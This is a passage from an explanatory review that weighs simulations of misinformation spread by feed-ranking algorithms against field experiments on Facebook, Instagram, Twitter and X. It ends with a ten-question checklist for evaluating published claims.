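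In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two feeds in February 2023 by asking 806 real users about the top ten tweets from each. Users rated the tweets in the ranked feed as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the users' political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75.

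The survey's results support models in which the advantage comes from a trait such as outrage, because ranking amplified such traits in real feeds, but the survey didn't measure misinformation. Users also rated the political tweets in the ranked feed as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed, so a high response rate in a model shouldn't count as evidence that people want such posts.

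### The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020

The largest test of a chronological feed gave the opposite result to most popularity-ranking simulations. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to move randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. These users saw more untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, its share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

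However, Facebook's ranked feed wasn't its usual one during the experiment, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes during that time, intended to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. In a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period.

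That drop probably explains only some of the gap. If the emergency changes had applied throughout the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content under the usual algorithm would still have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 ≈ 0.78). If they applied only from election day on 3 November, the remaining gap would be about 32%. These figures are rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. The gap would also be smaller if misinformation surged after the election and hid part of the changes' effect.

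Facebook didn't rank by popularity alone, so the result doesn't refute the simulations. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Meta aimed many of its ranking changes at low-quality sources. A ranked feed can combine a rule that favours engaging posts with a penalty for unreliable ones, and an experiment on the whole feed measures only their combined effect. A model meant to predict what Facebook's feed does has to include the penalty.

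A newer analysis of the 2020 data, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), covered all active adult users in the United States. The average user saw relatively little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and a small minority of users accounted for much of the exposure. These findings are hard to reconcile with a simulation like the one by Jakobsen and colleagues, in which 40% of agents engage with misinformation even under a random feed.

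In an accompanying experiment, the researchers cut exposure to these sources by about 70% for several months and detected no effect on the attitudes and beliefs they measured. Models that assume exposure leads directly to belief therefore need separate evidence for that assumption.

### Newer evidence from X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological to the ranked feed raised their engagement and made their policy priorities more conservative, but moving people the other way had no comparable effect.

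A likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left it. Simulations with a fixed network can't produce this asymmetry and would wrongly predict that switching the algorithm off undoes its effects. A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because in 2023 it already contained posts from accounts that users had found through ranking.

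The ranked feed demoted traditional news outlets, which fits the simulations to the extent that those outlets are the accurate sources. But conservative or activist posts aren't necessarily false, so this result doesn't measure misinformation.

In Pisani and colleagues' simulation, the chronological feed reduced engagement on average, which agrees in direction with the Facebook experiment and, more weakly, with the one on X. That is a modest success, since the model could hardly have matched the size of the effect when it assumes that people view the same number of posts in either feed. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

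Real feeds also change while researchers study them. *Friends as Sensors* reports that impressions per tweet for links to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among well-connected accounts on X between June and October 2024, while impressions for links to left-leaning outlets stayed flat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm, the election campaign or paid promotion was responsible. Whatever the cause, a model calibrated on June's impressions would have been wrong by October. In the same data, tweets linking to higher-rated news sites tended to get more impressions.

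*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) argues that published code can help trace a skew to the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights, paid verification or posts that the platform selects for extra reach. Of these, most simulations include only the ranking rule. If a real feed spreads more misinformation than a simulation predicts, the missing parts are a better place to look for the cause than the engagement advantage.

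### A checklist for published claims

A reader who meets the claim that an algorithm spreads misinformation can ask these questions:

1. **What did the researchers label?** A label for websites supports a claim about unreliable sources, not about false posts.
2. **Compared with what?** The paper should name its baseline, such as a random or chronological feed.
3. **A share of what?** The same feed can show less misinformation per post and more per link, as in the audit by Duskin and colleagues.
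4. **Where did the advantage come from?** It should be a measured difference in reactions per view.
5. **What happened with no advantage?** If the paper has no such run, add "if misinformation is this much more engaging" to its conclusion.
6. **Does the order of the algorithms hold from 1.07 to 2?** If it changes, the study can't say which algorithm is safer.
7. **How many runs and networks were there, and how much did they vary?** Five runs on one network can't separate algorithms whose results are close.
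8. **Which settings did the researchers choose without data?** Decay, network size and the share of misinformation deserve the most suspicion.
9. **Does the simulated feed resemble the platform in the headline?** Look for recency, personalisation and penalties for unreliable sources, and for the date of the algorithm it copies.
10. **Did the model predict anything that the researchers hadn't used to calibrate it?** Reproducing the calibration data is a minimum, and a match with a field experiment is much stronger evidence.
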